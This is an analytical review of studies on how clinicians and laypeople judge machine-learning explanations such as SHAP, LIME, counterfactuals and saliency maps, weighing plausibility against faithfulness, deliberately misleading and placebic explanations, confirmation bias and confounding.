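Physicians valued having explanations more than nurses did. On the same scale from −2 to +2, physicians rated the importance of explanations at 1.50 beforehand and 1.89 afterwards, while nurses' ratings stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians make more of the decisions that an explanation could inform, while nurses more often follow protocols. They report no effect of role on the four measures in the table, but the analysis they describe tested whether nurses gave higher or lower ratings overall, not whether the two groups favour different kinds of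 explanation. Only the importance ratings therefore support the paper's advice to tailor explanations to clinical roles.

Eighteen of the 39 clinicians (46 percent) wanted to see several kinds of explanation together, and seven of the 18 wanted all three. The paper's introduction states that clinicians "generally prefer" a combination, although fewer than half chose one. Counterfactuals and attributions each appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations, even though 15 of the 23 written comments about counterfactuals were negative. Clinicians may therefore welcome a kind of explanation as a supplement even if they dislike it on its own.

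### The reasons cardiologists gave

Interviews reveal more than ratings about why people prefer something. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany, and showed them a prototype that estimates the risk of decompensation, a rapid worsening of heart failure. Everyone judged the same patient, described by seven blood values, including NT-proBNP, which rises when the heart is under strain. SHAP's explanation was a bar chart, the counterfactuals were a table of three alternative sets of values, and Anchors produced a written rule with two conditions.

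Haas and colleagues report the average ranks and some of the first and last places. The other counts follow by arithmetic:

| Explanation | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactuals | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Anchors | 2 | 3 | 10 |

Ten of the 15 participants praised the SHAP chart's bars and colours, eight liked the overview it gave, and five mentioned how fast they could read it. One cardiologist said that a bar chart immediately shows what matters, whereas scanning numbers takes much longer. Ten participants said that the chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. One had expected NT-proBNP to be the most relevant value and was pleased that the chart confirmed it.

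SHAP also confused the most people. Seven were unsure about some part of it, such as what a SHAP value is, compared with six for the counterfactuals and four for Anchors. A short explanation from the interviewer usually cleared this up. Still, several people liked the SHAP chart even though they couldn't have interpreted its numbers without help.

The most common complaint about the counterfactuals was that the table took too long to read. Six people also mistook its three rows, which were separate scenarios, for a time series. But six saw the table as a possible guide to treatment, which worried some of their colleagues. The model gave a lower risk when haemoglobin was higher, and one cardiologist feared that this might prompt someone to wrongly give a transfusion. The internist pointed out that doctors can't directly influence NT-proBNP.

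Ten people found the Anchors rule too simple. "I already knew that," the internist said. The rule also covered every risk from 67 to 100 percent, so one cardiologist couldn't use it to decide which patient to see first. Those who liked the rule valued its brevity, and one suggested including such a rule in a letter to a general practitioner. Brevity doesn't seem to be the only problem, though a longer rule might have done better. Brown and colleagues tested rules with up to six conditions, which were no more popular than counterfactuals on most measures, and 32 of the 38 clinicians who answered said they wanted short rules.

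Eight of the 15 participants wanted to combine explanations, either all three or at least SHAP and the counterfactuals. One cardiologist proposed showing SHAP by default and opening the counterfactuals with a click. Haas and colleagues recommend this kind of layered design but didn't test one. They acknowledge that showing several explanations at once could overload clinicians, and that conflicting explanations could reduce their trust.

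Preference and trust also differed in the interviews. Twelve people said something positive about how the counterfactuals affected their trust in the predictions, and 11 did so for SHAP, but only one person ranked the counterfactuals first.

Since each kind of explanation had its own format, the rankings can't show whether cardiologists prefer attributions or simply prefer charts to tables and text. Brown and colleagues, however, drew both attributions and counterfactuals on graphs of the patient's measurements, and participants still preferred attributions. Format is therefore probably not the whole reason for the preference, although the additional features on the attribution charts make this hard to judge.

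### Heatmaps, trees and networks

According to Haas and colleagues' summary, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil interviewed 11 clinicians from various fields in 2025. The clinicians found SHAP easiest to interpret, counterfactuals more insightful but more demanding, and weighted rules closest to clinical reasoning. The interviews used a hypothetical example with dummy variables in place of real measurements.

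Doctors who are used to working with flowcharts may have a weaker preference for attribution. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians ten real COVID-19 cases each, along with predictions of whether the patient needed hospital or home care. The explanations came from SHAP, from AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree around the case, and from a Bayesian network, a separate model that displays how its variables depend on one another.

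For each patient, the clinicians picked the explanation they found most suitable. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72 percent of the time, while emergency physicians chose it 44 percent of the time and AraucanaXAI 36 percent. One emergency physician, who thought aloud while completing the survey, liked AraucanaXAI's trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Each specialty had only five doctors, so one doctor's taste could account for 20 percentage points. The Bayesian network did worst, but the comparison is uneven because it explained its own prediction while the other two explained a different model.

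The two clinicians who thought aloud averaged 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each tree, which fits what the German cardiologists said about speed. But individual clinicians varied a lot. Bergomi and colleagues had pairs of doctors rate the same cases, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were.

In a 2023 survey for *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024) asked 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists, to compare two attribution methods for scans. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal activity to colour the regions that most influenced its output, while LIME greyed out the regions that mattered least. Nineteen clinicians preferred Grad-CAM and six preferred LIME. Some worried that the grey areas would hide essential details. However,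 13 clinicians said that Grad-CAM's colours made the scans harder to read.

That comparison also has a technical problem. The paper describes applying Grad-CAM to one network, MobileNetV2, and LIME to another, ResNet-101. If the survey images followed this description, some of the clinicians' preference may reflect which network relied on more sensible parts of the lung.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attributions were more often linked to better opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations built on examples or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures. These findings are a reason to doubt that attribution, the most popular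 kind of explanation, is also the most useful. They do not settle the question, because Ud Din and colleagues consider the evidence methodologically fragile.

### Do people understand the charts they like?

The clinicians in these studies mostly reported their own understanding. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) describes a more direct test, with technically trained people who weren't experts in the model's field. Each person saw either LIME or SHAP explanations of a model that sorted housing into price classes, then answered questions about new cases.

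In a trial run, the researchers noticed that people interpreted feature names such as "crime rate" instead of reading the explanation, so they replaced the names with codes. In the medical studies, clinicians saw real names, as they would at work, so a cardiologist who says she understands a chart with NT-proBNP at the top may be relying on what she knows about NT-proBNP rather than the chart itself.

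Overall comprehension scores for the two explainers didn't differ significantly (13.7 for SHAP and 11.4 for LIME). SHAP scored clearly higher than LIME (8.2 against 5.4) on a case that the model classified with high confidence, but SHAP's score fell to 5.6 when the model's confidence was lower.

People were also bad at judging their own understanding. When the researchers asked 20 participants which of these two cases had been harder, 15 said the first, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second correctly. The clinicians in Brown and colleagues' study rated attributions as the easiest explanations to understand, but nobody tested whether the clinicians had read them correctly.

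The scale of SHAP's charts misled some participants, who took long bars to mean large effects. The software drew long bars even when every feature had contributed little. Brown and colleagues standardised the scores in their charts within each patient, which could cause a similar mistake. A high score showed that a feature mattered more than the patient's other features, but not how much it had raised the risk.

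The participants predicted the model's output more accurately after seeing counterfactual and misclassified examples. The number who correctly identified both a misclassified case's true label and the model's wrong prediction rose from 4 to 15 of 24 with LIME, and from 7 to 12 of 22 with SHAP. This gives some support to the clinicians who wanted several kinds of explanation together. But the participants answered the same questions about the same test cases both times, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

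### Would a false explanation have been just as popular?

None of the four clinician studies described here reports including a decoy, and some of the researchers screened their explanations for plausibility. Haas and colleagues had two cardiologists, each with over 40 years of experience, check the patient case and the explanations before the interviews. Brown and colleagues examined theirs for face validity. Such screening makes sense in a study of presentation, but it can remove explanations that look odd because the model is behaving oddly, which are the ones clinicians most need to see.

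Bergomi and colleagues came closest to including false explanations, though not on purpose. They chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, but an explanation can describe a wrong prediction faithfully. They also checked whether each explanation led to the same prediction as the model. SHAP matched in all 50 cases and AraucanaXAI in 48, so two of AraucanaXAI's trees misrepresented the model's output. Bergomi and colleagues don't report whether the clinicians who saw those trees noticed anything wrong. Matching the prediction is a weak test, because an explanation can match it while misrepresenting how the model reached it.

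Some participants in Ihongbe and colleagues' survey complained that LIME had highlighted unimportant areas of the scan. The survey could not establish whether LIME had explained the network badly or had accurately shown that the network relied on those areas.

Clinicians' preference for attribution charts is therefore evidence about how to present explanations, which is useful because they won't benefit from explanations they have no time to read. It doesn't show that they can recognise an accurate chart, since a false one would have the same colours and take the same 17 seconds to read. The main reason they gave that concerned a chart's content was that it agreed with their own judgement, which a false chart can also do.

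This also explains how practitioners can consistently like attribution charts without consistently choosing the same attribution method. Suppose a cardiologist always prefers a bar chart to a table or a rule because it is faster to read. If she sees bar charts from two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, for each of ten patients, both are equally fast to read, so she picks the one that better matches her expectations for that patient. She might choose LIME for five patients and SHAP for the other five.

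Brown et al. and Haas et al. each used only one attribution method, so they could not have observed this pattern. The cardiologists who ranked SHAP first were choosing a bar chart over a table and a rule, and they might have liked a LIME chart just as much. The clinicians who compared Grad-CAM with LIME had a clear favourite, but the two attributions looked different on every scan. A hospital that chooses bar charts because its doctors like them still has to decide which explainer should produce them.

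## Do experts judge an explanation by its truth to the model or by its fit with what they know?

A cardiologist may approve of an explanation because it agrees with her own judgement, because it is true to the model, or for both reasons. If the explanation is both plausible and faithful, her approval doesn't show which quality she responded to. An experiment can separate the two by using some explanations that are faithful but implausible and others that are plausible but unfaithful. Han and colleagues showed both kinds to doctors and computer-science students in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), and concluded that domain experts judge explanations by plausibility and laypeople by faithfulness. Their data support the claim about experts fairly well, but give little support to the claim about laypeople.

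### Two butterfly tasks and a chest X-ray

The participants were 22 doctors and 22 students. The researchers emailed doctors at an eye and ear hospital and radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital, and reached the students through their professors.

Everyone did three tasks that involved telling two categories apart. The first was to tell X-rays of lobar pneumonia, which appears as a white area in one lobe of the lung, from X-rays of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which appears as a darker region. The doctors had learned this in medical school, but the students hadn't. The second task was to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The researchers taught the students that males have black spots on their hindwings but told the doctors nothing, so the students were the experts. The third task was to tell monarchs from viceroys, and the researchers taught both groups how to do it.

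Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves and then saw an explanation of a model's prediction. The explanation consisted of a highlighted region and an F-score (the share of nearby points at which the explanation matches the model). The researchers had explained beforehand how to read the score.

The models were fictional, and the researchers drew the highlighted regions in Adobe Illustrator. They placed each region either on the part of the image that distinguishes the categories (plausible) or somewhere irrelevant (implausible), and gave each explanation an extreme F-score, such as 0.95 or 0.05. Each task had four images, one for each combination of plausible or implausible region and high or low F-score. Participants read that every model was 97 percent accurate and that each image involved a different model.

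After each explanation, participants advised an imaginary company or regulator on whether to adopt the model. They could reject it (−2), mildly reject it (−1), stay neutral (0), mildly recommend it (1) or recommend it (2). An effect of 1 means a shift of one step, such as from neutral to a mild recommendation.

### What changed the doctors' minds

The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised average trust. An asterisk marks an effect that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

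| Change in the explanation | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Students, X-rays (laypeople) | Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible region instead of implausible, high F-score | 1.81* | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Plausible region instead of implausible, low F-score | 1.11* | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| High F-score instead of low, plausible region | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| High F-score instead of low, implausible region | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.80* |

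Doctors trusted a model much more when the highlighted part of the lung made sense to them, even when a low F-score meant that the explanation barely described the model. One doctor wrote that the heat map was "more important than any F value stats".

But the doctors may not have ignored the F-score altogether. When the region was plausible, a high F-score added 0.82 points, almost half as much as plausibility added when the F-score was high. The p-value was 0.0026, which would count as significant in a study with a single test. The doctors seem to have rejected any model that appeared to rely on the wrong region, and given the F-score some weight when the region was plausible. This reading is tentative, because Han and colleagues didn't test whether the F-score mattered more for plausible regions than for implausible ones.

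In the butterfly tasks, people who had just been taught in a few lines which wing markings to look for showed roughly the same pattern as people with medical degrees. A plausible region raised their trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points, and every one of these effects was significant. The F-score's effects ranged from −0.11 to 0.50, and none was significant. This suggests that people use a highlighted region whenever they can tell whether it is right, and that the effect is not specific to medical training.

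The paper's statistics contain two mistakes. With 36 tests, the usual correction divides 0.05 by 36, which gives a threshold of about 0.0014, but the paper states 0.0001. This one is harmless, because the asterisks follow the correct threshold. (Several marked results have p-values between 0.0002 and 0.0008.)

The other mistake concerns the main result. The appendix gives the same test statistics, 5.78 and 4.5, for the two plausibility effects among doctors judging X-rays and among one of the groups judging monarch and viceroy butterflies, although the average effects were different. The p-values next to them are right for a group of 20 people. When 20 people answer in whole points, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, which is true of that butterfly group's 1.25 and 0.95 but not of the doctors' 1.81 and 1.11. The statistics therefore seem to belong to the butterfly task. The doctors'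 effects are larger and would probably pass the threshold anyway, but confirming this would require the correct figures.

### Did laypeople do better?

Han and colleagues write that laypeople "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness". They tested this four times, twice with doctors judging the sex of butterflies and twice with students judging X-rays. Only one of the four effects was significant, and it came from the doctors. The students' trust hardly changed on X-rays, whatever the explanation looked like. In their written answers, students said they relied on the F-score for X-rays, and one explained that "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". Their ratings show at most a weak reliance on it.

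The comparison between doctors and students is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. If expertise makes people too trusting of plausible explanations, the difference between the groups should be clearest when the region on the X-ray is plausible but the model's F-score is low. In that case, doctors didn't trust the model significantly more than students did (p = 0.15).

The paper is also unclear about who counted as a layperson. It says the analysis kept only laypeople who had classified all four images in a task wrongly. Someone who guesses between two categories gets all four wrong one time in 16, so this rule should have kept only one or two people out of 22. The published averages and p-values imply that the analysis kept 20 doctors and all 22 students. The researchers may instead have removed only people who got all four right, or counted "don't know" as a wrong answer.

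A more basic problem is that a layperson has no good reason to trust a model more because its explanation has a high F-score. A high score means that the explanation describes the model accurately, but that doesn't help a reader judge the model if she can't tell whether the highlighted patch of lung matters. All four models had the same stated accuracy, so the sensible response for a layperson was to rate them about equally. The students judging X-rays came closest to doing that.

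### Are the doctors making a mistake?

The doctors' approach is reasonable because they were asked about the model. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from the wrong part of the image is a bad model, and an explanation that highlights the wrong part is a sign that the model may be doing this. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, gives the example of a map that highlights patient information in the background of a scan instead of the tumour. The map is implausible, but it could be faithful to a flawed classifier. A radiologist would be right to reject the classifier after seeing that map.

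How strong the warning is depends on whether the explanation can be believed, and a small calculation shows by how much. Suppose that a sound model always uses the right region and a flawed model never does. Let $q$ be the probability that the explanation reflects the model. If it doesn't, it highlights the right region with probability $r$ whichever model is behind it. Seeing the right region highlighted then favours a sound model over a flawed one by a factor of

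$$\frac{q+(1-q)\,r}{(1-q)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the factor is 39 when $q$ is 0.95 and about 1.1 when $q$ is 0.05. (The F-score isn't exactly $q$, but the participants had no better estimate of it.) A plausible region should therefore raise trust a lot when the F-score is high and hardly at all when it is low. A high F-score should raise trust when the region is plausible and lower it when the region is implausible, since it confirms that the model is using the wrong region.

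By this standard, the doctors got two of the four comparisons right. Plausibility had a large effect on their ratings when the F-score was high, and a high F-score raised their ratings when the explanation was plausible. Their clearest error was adding 1.11 points for a plausible region when the F-score was low. They also failed to mark a model down further when a high F-score confirmed its flaw, although many may already have rejected it and been unable to rate it any lower.

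This failing is narrower than a general indifference to faithfulness, and the strange numbers in the experiment may have contributed to it. If a model can only answer "pneumonia" or "pneumothorax", reversing an explanation that matches the model at 5 percent of points would make it match at 95 percent. A low F-score makes more sense for a model that outputs probabilities. Doctors who had learned about the score only minutes earlier could reasonably have trusted their knowledge of anatomy more.

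At work, however, a doctor typically doesn't see an F-score, so she has to assume a value of $q$, and her defence fails if that value is too high. She also can't estimate $q$ from how sensible the charts look. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined ways of training image classifiers to use the intended evidence instead of a misleading shortcut. One method could make a classifier more robust to the shortcut and more inclined to favour the foreground while making its explanations less faithful. The paper concludes that faithfulness must be measured separately, not inferred from plausibility.

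The defence also assumes that experts know every pattern that could validly support a prediction. A model might predict well from a pattern that clinicians haven't noticed, and a faithful explanation of it would look wrong to them. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics used a system that showed the evidence for its predictions. They learned from disagreeing with it only when its reasoning was clinically plausible, and dismissed unfamiliar insights as artefacts of the algorithm. Their trust also collapsed when the system gave features illogical weights, for instance by treating a value of zero as a risk. Judging explanations by plausibility made them reject possible discoveries along with real errors. Errors may well be more common, in which case this habit is useful in everyday practice, though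 still a poor one for research.

Finally, the calculation assumes that an unfaithful explanation looks right at most half the time. If somebody has chosen the explanation because it looks right, $r$ is close to 1 and a plausible region is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Explanations built to mislead

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested what happens when someone does choose explanations that way. Its participants were 47 law students, whom the paper describes as domain experts. Sixteen claimed in-depth knowledge of how American judges decide on bail, and the other 31 claimed some familiarity.

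The researchers first showed the students 37 facts that a court might have about a defendant, and asked which ones a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to use past jail time and past failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model with the opposite properties, a set of if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students wanted. The model was right about 83 percent of the time. They also generated three explanations of it, also written as if-then rules, whose predictions matched the model's in 97 to 99 percent of cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

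| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and failure to appear | Would deploy the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own rules | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of features | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Explanation with neither pair | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired pair | Absent | Shown | 88% |

The paper's headline figure is that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when shown the last explanation as when shown the model's own rules. The groups were tiny, with one student out of 11 trusting the model after seeing its own rules and probably eight out of nine after seeing the last explanation. Even so, chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a thousand times, so the effect is real, though its size is uncertain.

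The students sensibly checked the explanation for race and gender. This worked when the explanation included them but failed when it left them out, even after a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. The researchers had asked the same students to name unacceptable features before showing them a model that used those features, which may have made the effect larger.

An explanation can match a model's predictions this closely and still be false when features are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani give a two-feature example. Let $x_1$ be a permitted feature and $x_2$ a prohibited one, and suppose the two are always equal in real data. The model predicts "risky" whenever $x_2 \geq 0$. An explanation that replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$ matches the model's prediction in every real case, although the model never uses $x_1$.

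This affects the F-score too. If a tester varies $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, with positive and negative values equally likely, agreement between the explanation and the model falls from 100 percent to 50 percent. So whether a faithfulness score exposes the false explanation depends on which inputs the tester tries. A doctor who checked the F-score would still need to know how it was computed.

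The researchers also let the six remaining students question the model's behaviour interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people can't establish much, but the result suggests that the students could recognise the flaw once they could ask about it.

### Explanations that contain nothing useful

An explanation can earn undeserved trust without being false. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) borrows an idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people waiting at a library's copying machine. When the favour was small, 60 percent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93 percent if the researcher said "because I have to make copies",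 which doesn't explain the need to go first.

Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people with a background in information technology a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. A third saw no explanations. Another third saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them. The rest saw explanations with some content, such as how the app would use age and weight to work out a minimum calorie intake. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm, so even the explanations with content didn't describe a real one.

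Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw full ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

With ten people per group, the researchers only describe these results and don't test them statistically. One of the empty explanations also included a promise that users would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the supposed reason did. Choosing lunch also carries little risk, so the researchers suggest repeating the study with high-risk decisions, such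 as medical ones.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used accurate information that had no bearing on whether the model was fair. The model predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7 percent, lower than the 94.8 percent it would have achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

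The participants were 83 crowdworkers recruited through Prolific. Each judged eight candidates. The baseline group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this plus short profiles of similar candidates and graphs of where the candidate stood on each feature.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than the baseline group did (25.3 compared with 16.8 on the study's scale) and were more satisfied with the explanation. Both groups with extra information rated the model as more racially fair, on average, than the baseline group did. Differences in perceived gender bias, overall bias and overall ethics weren't significant.

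No participant worked out what the model was doing, and only three came somewhat close. A law student thought the model unfair because exam scores, grades and law school rankings are imperfect predictors of who will pass the bar exam. The criticism was informed and reasonable, but the model used only race and gender. The student knew what ought to predict success and assumed that the model relied on it. Correll and colleagues had designed the displays to encourage that kind of mistake by showing every feature in the data. Lawyers might have recognized more often that the displays were misleading, or they might have made the student's mistake more often because they could think of more reasons for the model's predictions.

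People do not always accept a plausible but false explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw plausible but unfaithful explanations, which the researchers call bogus. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended towards their own intuitive choices. An explanation gives people something to disagree with, and in this task most people could form their own opinion of the songs.

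An implausible explanation can also reduce trust in a good model. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed while using it.

Few tests of this kind included practising clinicians. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation and found that half of them trusted false AI diagnoses. That figure alone doesn't show how many would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a larger study with clinicians, gives more direct evidence about the effect of explanations. It compared written explanations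 with highlighted images in a simulated clinical setting and found that the written ones led to severe overreliance. Explanations were most useful when they were correct for correct advice and incorrect for incorrect advice. When bad advice comes with a fluent explanation, clinicians lose a clue that the advice is wrong.

### Confirmation bias and the pull of a good story

Han and colleagues attribute the doctors' behaviour to a cognitive bias that comes with expertise, and Swamy and colleagues suspected something similar when educators chose a decoy. The usual name for this is confirmation bias, which Nickerson (1998), in the psychological review *Confirmation Bias*, defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. People typically don't notice they are doing it, and they do it even when they have nothing at stake.

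By this definition, a doctor who rejects a model for relying on the wrong part of the lung is using relevant knowledge, not being biased. The error in the X-ray experiment was to count a plausible region as evidence when the explanation barely described the model. Nickerson reviews many cases of this error. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, but people often consider only the first probability. A good model would highlight the plausible region, so seeing it highlighted feels like support, but the doctor also has to ask how often an unreliable explanation of a bad model would highlight the same region.

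An experiment by Peter Wason, which Nickerson describes, shows how such a belief can survive testing. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even numbers", proposed more even numbers and heard each time that their triplet fitted. If the rule was that the numbers increase, these tests could never show that the guess was wrong. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing an explainer only on textbook cases, where a faithful explainer and one that always highlights the textbook region would produce identical pictures.

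Expertise doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. Nickerson cites studies in which physicians, psychologists and engineers were overconfident about judgements in their own fields. Weather forecasters were relatively accurate about how far to trust their forecasts, which researchers attribute to constant and immediate feedback. A doctor eventually finds out whether many of her patients had pneumonia, but she never finds out whether a heat map described the model correctly, so experience gives her no way to improve at judging heat maps.

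Explaining a finding can also make it harder to give up. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, showed Stanford undergraduates case studies of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Half the students read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and the other half read that he preferred cautious ones. The researchers later told some of the students that they had invented the cases, had assigned the two versions at random and didn't know the true relationship between risk-taking and success. They then asked what percentage of the time good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option.

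The second of their two experiments, with 60 students, compared those who had written an explanation of the pattern with those who hadn't. The table gives the predicted percentage of risky choices for good firefighters minus the percentage for bad ones.

| | Saw a risky success | Saw a cautious success | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never learned that the cases were false | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
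| Learned it, without having written an explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |
| Learned it after writing an explanation | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |

About half the gap remained after students learned that the evidence was worthless, and about two-thirds remained among those who had explained it. On this measure alone, the added effect of writing an explanation could be due to chance, but it was significant when the researchers combined the measure with two others. In their first experiment, the belief lasted better among students who had given a general reason, such as that fighting fires requires a willingness to take risks, than among those who had only restated the pattern. The second experiment found a similar difference, but it was not significant.

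Experts who see a feature attribution often do what these students did. When a chart showed educators in Swamy and colleagues' study that time per correct answer was a sign of failure, several said the reason was that the later quizzes were too difficult. If the chart had turned out to be false, they might well have kept some of their belief in the link, because their explanation no longer depended on the chart. Nobody appears to have tested this with post-hoc explanations.

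Such a leftover belief isn't always unreasonable. Anderson and colleagues point out that false evidence can lead someone to think of a real mechanism, or to remember other evidence that is still valid. A teacher with years of experience is more likely to have such evidence than an undergraduate thinking about firefighters for the first time. But the two groups of undergraduates kept opposite beliefs equally easily, and they can't both have been right. Two teachers could also keep opposite beliefs if one had explained a LIME chart that showed starting quizzes early as a good sign and the other had explained a SHAP chart that showed it as a bad one.

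## Do experts accept a story that a confounder could produce?

A teacher can form a false belief even from an accurate chart. In a hypothetical course of 200 students, half already know some of the subject. Students with prior knowledge mostly watch the videos early, and the rest mostly watch them late. Watching early has no effect on whether anyone passes.

| | Watch early | Watch late | Pass rate if early | Pass rate if late |
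| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With prior knowledge | 80 students | 20 students | 90% | 90% |
| Without prior knowledge | 20 students | 80 students | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100 students | 100 students | 80% | 50% |

The bottom row makes early watching look very effective, since 80 early watchers pass compared with 50 late watchers. Of the 80, 72 have prior knowledge of the subject and 8 don't. Of the 50, 18 have it and 32 don't. The gap exists only because more of the early watchers already knew the subject. Prior knowledge is the confounder, since it leads students to watch early and also helps them pass.

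Suppose a model's only input is when each student watched. Its best predictions of the chance of passing are 0.80 for early watchers and 0.50 for late ones, with an average of 0.65. Because there is only one feature, SHAP attributes an early watcher's entire +0.15 difference from the average to watching early. That score is faithful to the model. But a teacher who reads it as advice would expect the number of students who pass to rise from 130 to 160 if everyone watched early, when it would actually stay at 130.

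Suppose a coin flip had decided who watched early, and early watchers had still passed at 80 percent and late watchers at 50. Early watching would then be the likely reason for the gap, and the same chart would have been good advice. Yet the model and the SHAP score would be the same as before, which illustrates a general point Heskes and colleagues made about Shapley values. A more faithful explainer therefore wouldn't help the teacher tell the two courses apart.

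Adding prior knowledge to the model helps. The model then learns to predict 0.90 for students who have it and 0.40 for students who don't, regardless of when they watch. The usual version of SHAP fills in unknown features as though they were independent. For a student with prior knowledge who watches early, it assigns +0.25 to the knowledge and 0 to watching early.

Another version of SHAP fills in unknown features with values typical of similar students. If it knows only that a student watches early, it expects 0.80, because most early watchers have prior knowledge. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can arrive gives

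$$\phi_{\text{early}}=\tfrac12(0.15+0)=0.075,\qquad \phi_{\text{prior}}=\tfrac12(0.25+0.10)=0.175$$

Early watching keeps half of its original score even though the model no longer uses it. So a teacher needs to know which version of SHAP produced her chart, even if her model includes the confounder.

No study seems to have tested what experts conclude from a chart like this when the researchers know of a confounder. The closest evidence that experts accept a confounded story comes from the educators' interviews, where a hidden cause is possible but nobody established one. The clearest evidence that people read unsupported conclusions into a chart comes from lay readers. The best-known case of someone catching a hidden cause, the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk, is a single anecdote. Clinicians have also followed biased models despite explanations, but failing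 to spot a bad model is a different mistake from misreading a good one.

### When does a score point to a cause?

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when a feature's effect on a model reveals a cause in the world. They studied a simpler quantity than the SHAP value. Switch one feature on and off, keep the person's other features fixed, and see how far the prediction moves. For a feature $X_i$, with the other features $X'$ held at the values $x'$, this is

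$$P(y\mid X_i=1,\,X'=x')-P(y\mid X_i=0,\,X'=x')$$

where the model supplies both probabilities. The average over a whole dataset is the feature's average effect. In the invented course, early watching has an average effect of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 in the model that sees nothing else, and 0 in the model that also sees prior knowledge.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the average effect is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that four conditions hold. The data must contain every relevant variable, no feature may be a consequence of the outcome, the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, and the statistical independences in the data must match the causal structure. To illustrate the general problem, they give an example in which changing ice cream sales from low to high in the data raises the predicted number of drownings, although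 ice cream does not cause drownings.

An expert can check some of these conditions more easily than others. A teacher knows that students watch the videos before they sit the exam, so she can rule out features that come after the outcome. She will find it much harder to judge whether the data contain every relevant variable, because she has to think of variables that are missing.

The theory also covers unobserved causes. Cheng and colleagues define a proxy as an observed effect of an unobserved direct cause, and early watching is a proxy when prior knowledge is missing from the data. They accept proxies as suitable substitutes for those causes, so by their account a non-zero effect for early watching is not an error.

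Accepting such a story makes sense if the expert wants to know whether the model is reasonable, but not if she wants to change the course, because forcing students to watch videos early doesn't give them prior knowledge. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts compare the causes a model appears to use with the causes they know, and trust the model more when they match. That match supports using the model for prediction, but a teacher could easily take it as support for a new rule about watching videos.

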